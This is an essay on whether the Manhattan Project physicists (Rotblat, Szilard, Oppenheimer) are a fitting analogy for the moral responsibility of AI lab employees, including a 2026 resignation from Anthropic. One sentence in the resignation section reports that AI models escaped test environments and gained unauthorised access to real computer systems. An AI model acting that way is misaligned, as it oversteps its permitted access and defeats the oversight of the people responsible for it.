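# The Manhattan Project scientists as an analogy for AI lab employees' moral responsibility

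## What is being compared: the bomb scientists and AI lab staff

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme, run by the US Army with British participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People who work at frontier AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models, often compare themselves with its scientists. They and their critics use the comparison to argue about what a person should do when helping to build a technology whose consequences they fear. Three physicists supply most of the examples. Joseph Rotblat quit the project, Leo Szilard stayed and petitioned over the bomb's use, and J. Robert Oppenheimer left that decision to the government and later spoke of guilt.

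### From the 1939 letter to Nagasaki

Szilard, who was born in Hungary, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Five years later, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, which gave him a material that might sustain one. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had prepared for President Franklin Roosevelt. They told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was close, that it would release vast amounts of power and might make a new kind of bomb possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled.

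Writers tend to give this letter too much credit. Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, an essay of August 2026, that it precipitated the Manhattan Project, but Roosevelt at first set up only a small advisory committee. He approved a serious effort in October 1941, after British physicists had argued that a bomb was feasible, and the Army took charge the next year. People also disagree about how to judge the letter. An essayist on Portside, a left-wing news site, calls it the nuclear age's "first great act of scientific responsibility", but Einstein came to regard signing it as a great mistake.

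General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the project in September 1942. He chose Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, to direct Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. Szilard worked at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago, where a team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944 and left before the end of the year. The project employed more than 100,000 people and cost $2 billion, almost 1 per cent of annual US output at the time, according to the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*.

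Fear of a German bomb drove the early work. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team went through German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The German authorities had decided against a crash effort in 1942, but the Allies had not known this. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Los Alamos laboratory kept working, tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, and supplied the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Much of the moral argument about the scientists concerns what they did in the roughly eight months between the Strasbourg discovery and Hiroshima.

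### AI staff who make the comparison themselves

In 2023 Anthropic, which then had 160 employees, invited the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose to spend several weeks inside the company. His article, *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (Roose 2023), reported that some of the staff "compared themselves to modern-day Robert Oppenheimers", weighing moral choices about a technology that could change history. One employee told him there was a 20 per cent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade. Roose does not name or count the people who invoked Oppenheimer, and he met others, including the co-founder Ben Mann, who were fairly relaxed. The article is good evidence that the comparison circulated inside the company, but weak evidence of how many people there took it seriously.

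Roose also noticed that employees were reading Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a 1986 history of some 900 pages. In summer 2026, Cory Weinberg of The Information reported that Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies and had brought Rhodes to San Francisco to speak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the book among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Szilard. The choice is odd in at least one respect, since Amodei runs the company and Szilard never ran anything on the project. Rhodes himself sees the moment as less exceptional than his readers do. He told Weinberg that he was struck by the "moral panic side" of AI, which he had seen with every new technology back to the burning of coal, and that societies slowly surround new technologies with legal and moral controls.

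Outside Anthropic, an AI scientist writing in Scientific American has wondered whether a future Nobel Peace Prize will go to the people who clean up after AI researchers. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) made the comparison in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, addressed to an audience that included many AI workers before a private screening of the film. He told them that people who work on AI while deeply worried about it seem to be in a situation "akin to participants in the Manhattan Project". He had recently met a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When asked why they worked there, the person answered, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

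Money has become more important since then. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic, the firm Roose visited, as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement. Ivan Vendrov, a former employee writing from near the site of the July 1945 test, thinks nobody can understand Anthropic without imagining the Los Alamos physicists on the morning after the test (*Anthropic are the Good Guys*, 2026). He does not mean this as praise, because he thinks good people who see themselves as the only responsible adults can accumulate power with a clear conscience.

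### What has to match

An argument from analogy applies a verdict on one case to another because the two share features. Here the first case is a physicist working on the bomb in 1944 or 1945, and the second is a researcher or engineer at an AI company. The shared features must include the ones the verdict was based on. Other similarities, such as long hours, brilliant colleagues and a feeling of living through history, don't strengthen the argument. If Rotblat was right to leave because the reason for building the bomb had gone, his example is a reason for an AI employee to leave only if that employee's reason for doing the work has gone too.

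The physicists' moral responsibility plausibly depended on several things, including what they could foresee, what the bomb was for, whether a worse actor was about to build it, what one person could change by leaving or objecting, and who decided on its use. An argument from their case to AI lab staff can also fail because the verdict on the physicists was itself wrong.

The race rationale is the argument that one must build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise have it first. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Rhodes's book for the physicists' reasons and found an early and unusually clear statement of this argument. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote that a uranium bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they added that Germany might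 be developing one, that no shelter would protect people against it, and that the best reply would be a counter-threat with the same weapon.

That reasoning depends on facts about the rival. It justifies having a bomb as a deterrent for as long as Germany might get one, but not using it to attack a country without a bomb. It can also rest on an honest mistake, as it did for the physicists, who had reason to fear a German bomb although none was coming. An AI employee who relies on the race rationale therefore needs a view on who the worse actor is, how close that actor is, and what news would change the employee's mind.

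The replaceability argument is that one person's leaving changes nothing because someone else will do the work. A similar argument applies to whole projects. Tallarita notes that some physicists thought the bomb was inevitable, and remarks that if it was, there was no point in asking whether to build it. That doesn't follow, because a refusal could still have affected when the bomb was built and who had it first. Barak, who also thinks that what can be built will be built, estimates that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably to several countries at about the same time. It is hard to say whether that would have been better. A single resignation delays a project far less than a collective refusal, and perhaps not at all, so the replaceability argument is strongest when applied to one replaceable engineer.

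Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, had told Roose that a developer who truly believes language models carry existential risk ought to stop building more advanced ones. Amodei answered that Anthropic needs powerful models to study their dangers, and that the discoveries that make models dangerous often help to make them safe. He also argued, as a thought experiment, that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people without such scruples would build it. This resembles the replaceability argument, except that leaving would make things worse rather than change nothing. An employee can believe both arguments only by holding that the company could replace their skills but not their conscience, and such an employee should be able to point to something that is different because of their conscience. Roose found the thought experiment the least convincing of the three answers,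 partly because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure once safety starts to make it fall behind competitors.

Neither argument settles who is to blame, because people can contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. They contribute if their work is part of what causes the harm. They are to blame only if they also knew or should have known what the work was for, had a real choice, and lacked a good enough reason to go on. Most of the workers who separated uranium for the project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. They contributed to the destruction of Hiroshima, but few people would blame them for it. Oppenheimer knew what the work was for. An equally able director might have taken his place, which affects how much difference he made but does not by itself excuse him, just as a getaway driver is not excused because the gang had a second driver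 ready.

Contributing to a technology can also create duties for people who are not to blame for anything. Bomb scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes technically trained people as having an ethical obligation over how others apply their work. Someone can accept that obligation and still think the scientists were right to build the bomb.

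### Objections to the comparison

Much of the criticism of the nuclear analogy concerns what governments should do, and an employee wondering whether to resign can accept a good deal of it. The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina wrote *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* around 2019, in response to calls for a crash programme in AI. They point out that the Manhattan Project could draw on half a century of atomic physics, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence, so a crash programme in AI would be a riskier investment. They add that no AI project was anywhere near the Manhattan Project's cost, about $30 billion at prices when they wrote. Both points concern whether a government should fund such a programme, and the one about cost is now badly out of date, as the valuation Nolan reports for a single lab suggests.

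Most of the dispute over arms-race language also has little direct bearing on lab employees. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, collects examples of this language: a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with sudden nuclear attack risks a return to the all-or-nothing thinking that fed the nuclear arms race. A critic in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, rejects the idea that human-level AI would be a "wonder weapon" giving its first owner a decisive advantage. This last objection does bear indirectly on employees, because if coming first decides little, the race is a much weaker reason to work at a lab.

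The other differences Martin and Halina describe bear more directly on individual decisions. The bomb was a well-defined problem, and everyone on the project knew after the July test that they had succeeded, whereas AI researchers have no agreed test for general intelligence. A worried physicist could tie a decision to an event such as Germany's defeat, but an AI employee with similar worries faces one model release after another and can postpone the decision each time without ever seeming to have made it.

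The Army also gathered its experts in remote places under strict secrecy, whereas AI is a commercial industry with many employers. AI staff are therefore freer than the physicists were to resign and speak publicly, and have less excuse for silence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about AI's risks. Fortune (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon, the latest in a line of public warnings by people leaving AI labs, passed 100 million views within days. Public attention does not necessarily influence a company, but nobody at Los Alamos could have published such a warning in 1944.

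The bomb scientists were driven by the threat of Hitler, and Martin and Halina write that concerns about AI do not reach that scale. Many lab employees would disagree; Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The larger difference is that the physicists feared the enemy's bomb, while worried AI staff largely fear their own product. An Allied bomb could at least counter a German one, but an AI system that its makers cannot control is dangerous whoever finishes it first. The argument for building it first applies to that danger only if the front-runner is also better at keeping the system under control, which needs its own evidence.

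Martin and Halina concede one strong similarity: the scientists who built the bomb did not control how it was used, and Martin and Halina expect the same to be true of those who build AI. This matters to anyone who stays at a lab to influence how AI is used. Posner writes that the bomb scientists felt impotent, but *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) concludes that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a responsibility to match. How much one can ask of an AI lab employee depends on which view is true of AI labs. Gibbons gives a reason to think the labs differ from Los Alamos. A US president alone can order a nuclear launch, but the heads of AI companies themselves decide when to release a model. An employee who objects to a release works for the person who makes that decision, and may have better access to that person than a Chicago physicist had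 to the president.

The clearest difference is that the Manhattan Project existed to make a weapon, which had one use, whereas AI has many. Barak argues that making AI more capable can also make it safer, as with self-driving cars. An AI employee who leaves may therefore give up doing real good as well as harm, and any harm may come from a stranger's misuse or an unintended loss of control. People also dispute whether catastrophe is likely at all, while physicists could estimate a bomb's power with pen and paper before anyone had built one. Employees who sincerely think the risk negligible are not in Szilard's position, and his example gives them little guidance. The start-up executive who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent cannot use the disagreement among experts as an excuse, because that was the executive's own estimate.

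## The case for refusing: Joseph Rotblat's departure and the Pugwash conferences

Refusal means declining to join a project, or leaving it, because one judges it wrong to take part. The best-known example at Los Alamos is Joseph Rotblat. His memoir "Leaving the Bomb Project" appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1985, and an American museum of nuclear history reproduces much of it as *Rotblat Account*. Current accounts of his motives draw mostly on this memoir and his later interviews, so they depend largely on his own word.

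### Why he joined and why he left

In February 1939, while in Poland, Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction fast enough to cause an enormous explosion. He tried to forget the idea, because he thought scientists should not work on weapons. That summer he took his calculations to his former supervisor, Ludwik Wertenstein. According to the memoir passages collected in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Wertenstein found no error, said he would never do such work himself, and declined to advise on the moral question. Rotblat then returned to Liverpool, where he held a fellowship under the physicist James Chadwick, without his wife Tola, who was recovering from an operation. War broke out two days later. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and that overcame his scruples.

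Rotblat justified starting work on the bomb by arguing that if Hitler got one, the Allies could stop him from using it only by threatening to retaliate with their own. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he said they needed to work on the bomb "in order that it should not be used". A few months after Rotblat, Frisch and Peierls reached the same argument for racing to build a bomb.

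The argument weakened almost as soon as Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944. He saw how much effort the bomb demanded even from an economy undamaged by war, and he concluded that Germany would probably lose before it could build one. He kept working because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. In March, General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat vouched for the meaning of the remark but not the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that the remark was a betrayal of an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and he sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he foresaw between East and West.

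Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to an intelligence report, the Germans had given up on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for what he called an altruistic purpose. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule. The rest of the dossier was invented, with dates that Rotblat could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

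Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and in his memoir he asks why they did not leave too. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. These scientists meant to join the debate about using the bomb after the test, which left them three weeks to influence the decision. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came, when it would be too late to affect the bomb's use in the war. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people part of a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide.

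People who cite Rotblat as the man who got it right give him more credit than he claimed. Forty years later he wrote that, since he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he "would not behave in the same way" in a similar situation. He evidently feared repeating the mistake of working on the bomb, and he explained that moral ideas "get thrown overboard" once fighting starts.

### Doubts about the story

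Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued at a public session in 2012 that Rotblat was in effect pushed out. In Brown's account, the British had brought French scientists into the project's Canadian branch, and they now wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves was alarmed, the British and American governments quarrelled, and it suited Chadwick to remove everyone who was not British from the British mission. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he had refused to change nationality because he felt a duty to return to Poland and rebuild science teaching there, and Groves had admitted him only as an exception.

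Brown's and Rotblat's accounts can both be true. Wellerstein dates the French quarrel to December 1944, but Rotblat remembered that it was in November that he heard the news about Germany and decided to stop. If both dates are right, the quarrel did not prompt his request, though it may explain why Chadwick was willing to let him go. According to a Digital Commonwealth summary of an interview, Rotblat also said that the American authorities nearly blocked his departure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted him gone. But this, like the November date, is his own testimony, and Wellerstein had not yet read Brown's book when he wrote.

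Other details complicate the story. When Rotblat first told it, he warned that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" that might be important. One was surely his family. The agreed excuse about his wife was partly true, since he had heard nothing from her and learned only in March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp. He also wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on the train to New York and never turned up. But according to the University of Warsaw's lecture slides *Józef Rotblat (1908-2005)* (2024), an archive in Cambridge holds many of his personal papers from Los Alamos.

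Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, commented on Wellerstein's post that Rotblat stayed for another eight months after Groves's dinner remark, and suggested that the news about Germany was a more likely cause of his leaving. In Rotblat's own account, too, the remark troubled him, but he left when the German programme turned out not to exist. This weakens the case as an example of moral revulsion but makes it more useful as a precedent, because he based his decision on a fact that he could check.

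Rotblat continued to do nuclear work after he returned to Liverpool. According to the CERN Courier, one of his tasks there was to collate the data that British scientists brought home from the Manhattan Project. Brown told the 2012 session that Rotblat also taught nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join Britain's own atomic programme. He resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics after Hiroshima. In December 1944 he had refused only to go on building a bomb at Los Alamos when Germany had none.

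### Was he the only one?

Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls him the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds. Edward Condon and Felix Bloch also left, but neither departure is known as a protest against the bomb. Condon left Los Alamos in 1943 after six weeks, saying he found the extreme concern with security "morbidly depressing", and later worked for the project from outside. Bloch left the same year for radar research at Harvard. The Army made Rotblat hide his reasons and could have hidden another person's too, so the most one can say is that no one else is known to have left on moral grounds.

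Other physicists refused to work on the bomb at all. The Warsaw lecture names several, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, and people often add the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti. Their refusal was cleaner than Rotblat's because they contributed nothing to the weapon. It was also riskier if one took the German threat seriously in 1942, because a general refusal by Allied physicists would have left the Allies without an answer to a German bomb. Rotblat's example appeals to AI staff partly because he took that danger seriously, and so began from a position much like theirs.

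### Rotblat's example in AI

In a 2023 talk to AI workers, Nielsen presented Rotblat as one of four "caricatures" of moral choice. He considered Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who gave the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union, morally serious people who made a terrible error. Robert Wilson half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, stayed until the bombs fell on Japan, and regretted it. The other two cases were Oppenheimer and Rotblat. Rotblat left the most important colleagues of his career at a crucial time, without expecting his departure to affect the project. Nielsen plainly admired him but did not tell his listeners to resign, saying he was not yet confident which choices to recommend.

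Another comparison, in the Scientific American essay on the 2024 Nobel prizes, likens Rotblat to Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from the AI company Stability AI because it trained models on copyrighted work without paying, and to Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI over similar concerns. Both men gave up good positions on principle, but the likeness is weak because they objected to how their companies obtained material, and neither had joined, as Rotblat had, to beat a rival who turned out not to exist. The essay also compares Meitner with Meredith Whittaker, who in 2018 voiced Google workers' objections to a Pentagon drone contract that the company later dropped. But Whittaker was protesting from within, which Meitner never did. The Common Dreams essay on doomsday machines credits scientists in general with considerable influence, but Rotblat's departure is poor evidence for that because it had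 no visible effect on the work at Los Alamos.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is a closer match. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". In a TIME interview, reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he had decided to leave because progress was speeding up and was not under control, rather than because of any single breakthrough. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

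He also gave up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, whereas other researchers who had resigned over safety presumably kept theirs. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he was if anything more critical of OpenAI than of Anthropic. According to CTech, he wrote that many OpenAI staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race.

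Rotblat left in silence, while Coxon publicly called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Rotblat could not explain himself even to the people in the next laboratory, so nobody learned from his exit that a competent physicist thought the reason for the bomb had gone, at the one time when his colleagues might have used that information. Coxon's colleagues were able to respond to him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger evidently agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay.

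Coxon's warning had weaknesses too. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. His case also rests more on prediction than Rotblat's did. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

### From leaving to Pugwash

The replaceability argument implies that Rotblat's departure achieved nothing, and the bomb was ready seven months later. Nielsen accepts that Rotblat expected no effect on the project, but denies that this made it fine to take part. He thinks the private moral thinking behind the departure started a chain of thought that led to Pugwash, the international conferences of scientists on nuclear arms and world affairs. He also thinks a choice can matter because it leads to later conduct that nobody could have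 foreseen.

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with more than twice the expected force and scattered radioactive dust over islanders and a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat obtained data on the fallout from Japanese scientists and worked out that the bomb's uranium casing had also undergone fission, which explained the contamination. He said on British television that official statements were false. His campaigning brought him together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and in July 1955 they issued an appeal for disarmament with eleven signatories, including Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Rotblat ran the organisation that grew out of the meeting as secretary-general until 1973.

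Pugwash met in private and published final documents but no speeches, so scientists from hostile states could try out ideas that official delegates could not have raised. The Warsaw lecture credits the conferences with background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the two 1972 treaties on anti-missile defences and biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, said that a Pugwash back channel had laid the groundwork for the talks that ended the Vietnam War.

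It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. When Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, the chairman of the Norwegian committee said that the movement had "probably played a not insignificant part" in the earlier treaties. That is cautious for a speech honouring the winners, but it is probably about as much as the evidence allows, since the treaties also depended on governments wanting them.

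Critics thought Pugwash gave the Soviet Union a platform. In 1982 it met in Poland, then under martial law, and its leaders visited General Jaruzelski, who had imposed it. State television welcomed the visit. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet bomb designer turned dissident, sent a letter from Gorky, where he was confined, but Pugwash did not make it an official conference document. When accused of naivety, Rotblat used to say that conversation was humanity's only way to survive. He may have been right, but Pugwash depended on Soviet participation, which gave it a reason to keep quiet about Soviet prisoners.

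The influence Pugwash did have came through people with access to governments, whom a back channel needs at each end. In the Vietnam case, the American contact was Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who was then a consultant to the State Department. Rotblat wrote that at Pugwash he again met colleagues from the Manhattan Project, most of whom had stayed until the bomb was finished, so leaving early was clearly not a condition of taking part. The story of his own departure cannot have given him much public authority in 1957, because the public did not learn it until 1985. He contributed expertise, contacts and an exceptional ability to organise.

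Nielsen's reply therefore supports only the modest point that people who say "my leaving will change nothing" are claiming to know more than they can. Leaving may have changed Rotblat in ways that made his later work possible, though he attributed his change of direction to having worked on the bomb at all. And if nobody could have foreseen the benefit, it cannot have been a reason for leaving in 1944. Unforeseen effects can also be bad, as Nielsen's own example of Fuchs and Hall suggests. The better defence of Rotblat, which does not depend on Pugwash, is that he had agreed to help build a terrible weapon for one reason, that reason had gone, and others' willingness to continue did not give him a new one.

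### When is a race over?

That defence applies to AI staff only if they can tell when their own reason for doing the work no longer holds. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, gives this problem its fullest treatment in *Are you really in a race?*. He pairs Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who in the late 1950s believed, like many American experts, that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. Both men were sincere but wrong. Germany had decided against the effort that Americans feared, and the Soviet Union did the same in 1958. Belfield argues that each American sprint mainly sped up dangerous developments on one side only.

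Belfield thinks the physicists were arguably right, given what they knew, to seek a deterrent at the start, and he does not conclude that every sprint is a mistake. He criticizes what came later, when evidence against the race arrived and almost nobody acted on it. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which he wrote with Ruhl, makes the same point about states. It asks governments to examine such claims dispassionately, because fear of a rival can produce a build-up that poorly matches the actual threat.

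AI staff are unlikely to receive news as decisive as Chadwick's. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with Chinese companies, all of which are building advanced models. If the AI race involves a mistake, it is more likely to be about how close or reckless the nearest rival is, or how much harm would come from finishing second. Coxon hinted at such a mistake when he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead.

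The rival can also change without anyone deciding it should. Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German bomb, Groves was already thinking of the Soviet Union in March 1944, and by the summer of 1945 many of the physicists were working to defeat Japan. Someone who joined an AI lab to keep a less careful American company from building advanced AI first, and who now stays because of China, has a new reason for the work. That reason may be good, but it needs as much scrutiny as the decision to join did.

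Different versions of the rationale would end under different conditions. If an employee believes that a more careful company should lead, the rationale ends when the company stops being more careful, whatever its competitors do. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, good evidence that Chinese labs were far behind would weaken the rationale, and so would an agreement to slow down that both sides could verify. The rationale can also fail while the race is at its fastest, if an employee comes to believe, as Coxon does, that the companies do not have the technology under control.

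It also matters who tells people about their rivals. Norris writes that Groves tried to limit what the scientists heard about the German programme so that they would keep working, and Rotblat learned of it because Chadwick told him. AI staff can test a competitor's released models for themselves, but they know much less about its unreleased ones, and their own employer gains if they assume the worst. For Belfield, even clear information about rivals would not settle whether to leave. He advises that people need not stay if they turn out not to be in a race and also have no influence over the project, and an employee who thinks the race is a mistake may still believe they have some influence.

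## The case for staying and objecting from inside: the Szilard petition

Dissent from inside means staying in a project while trying to change its aims, pace or use. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project with the 1939 letter, tried this at the Met Lab in 1945. With the German threat gone, he kept his post and spent the spring and summer trying to get a warning to the president.

### Byrnes, Franck and the petition

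Szilard hoped to reach Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in April. Szilard then took a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes flatly refused to pass it on.

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Met Lab, reported this in Chicago, and a group led by the physicist James Franck had a reply ready by 11 June. They argued largely on grounds of American security, warning that other countries might have bombs within ten years and that the United States would then be badly exposed because so much of its population and industry was in a few large cities. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would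 make an international agreement harder to reach, and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited area.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. As the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts, an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. On 16 June a scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, its main author, later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

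Szilard then began collecting signatures. In his draft of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned, and asked Truman not to use the bomb "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed. Szilard never submitted this draft, and rewrote it to win wider support.

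The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the New Mexico test, and omits the earlier passages about ruthlessness. Szilard and his co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They accepted that the country might then find itself "forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs", but asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They did not ask anyone to stop work. Seventy people signed, only eleven more than had signed the stronger draft. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner, an assistant director of the laboratory, and many junior chemists and research assistants.

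The petition's request was so moderate that Truman might have read it and gone ahead anyway. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future. Szilard could have objected that the terms were not detailed, but a president who wanted to use the bomb could have considered the petition's first condition met.

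### The duty of those who know

Szilard sent the 3 July draft to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He admitted that the petition might have little chance of influencing events, but he wanted many scientists on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. He pointed out that those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty, while the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. He also argued that the American public's ignorance of the choice increased the responsibility of the people who had worked on the bomb, because "they alone are in a position to form an opinion".

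Szilard's argument is a strong one for speaking up, but it does not by itself show that one should stay. A physicist who resigned would have known just as much, although, like Rotblat, he could not have spoken about it. AI staff can speak out after they leave, as Coxon did, but they can no longer see unreleased models. The argument therefore still has some force for an employee who knows something about those models that the public does not and is willing to act on it.

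### What the Chicago scientists wanted

Compton also had the Met Lab's scientists polled. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, the chemist Farrington Daniels (1945) reported 150 secret votes on five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
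| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The meaning of the result depends on what the voters understood by a "military demonstration in Japan". Some may have pictured an explosion over empty land or water, and others an attack on a naval base, or even one bomb on a city followed by a pause, which is close to what happened at Hiroshima. The contrast with an "experimental" demonstration suggests a real target, while the words "before full use" suggest something short of an ordinary attack. If everyone who chose this option meant a harmless explosion, 127 of the 150 voters wanted Japan to have at least a warning before the bomb killed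 anyone. If they all meant an attack, 92 voters accepted one without a warning. Even at the centre of the dissent, only 19 opposed any military use of the bomb in the war.

The online transcript of Daniels's memo dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Histories of the project usually give 12 July, which was a Thursday, so the 18 is probably a copying error. If so, the scientists voted before the New Mexico test, when nobody yet knew that the bomb would work. The sample was imperfect because section chiefs chose which members of their groups to ask.

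### What happened to the petition and its signers

The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge, where 67 people signed, until the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. Secrecy also limited how many people knew enough to sign.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. When it reached Stimson's office, Truman was still in Europe, and an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

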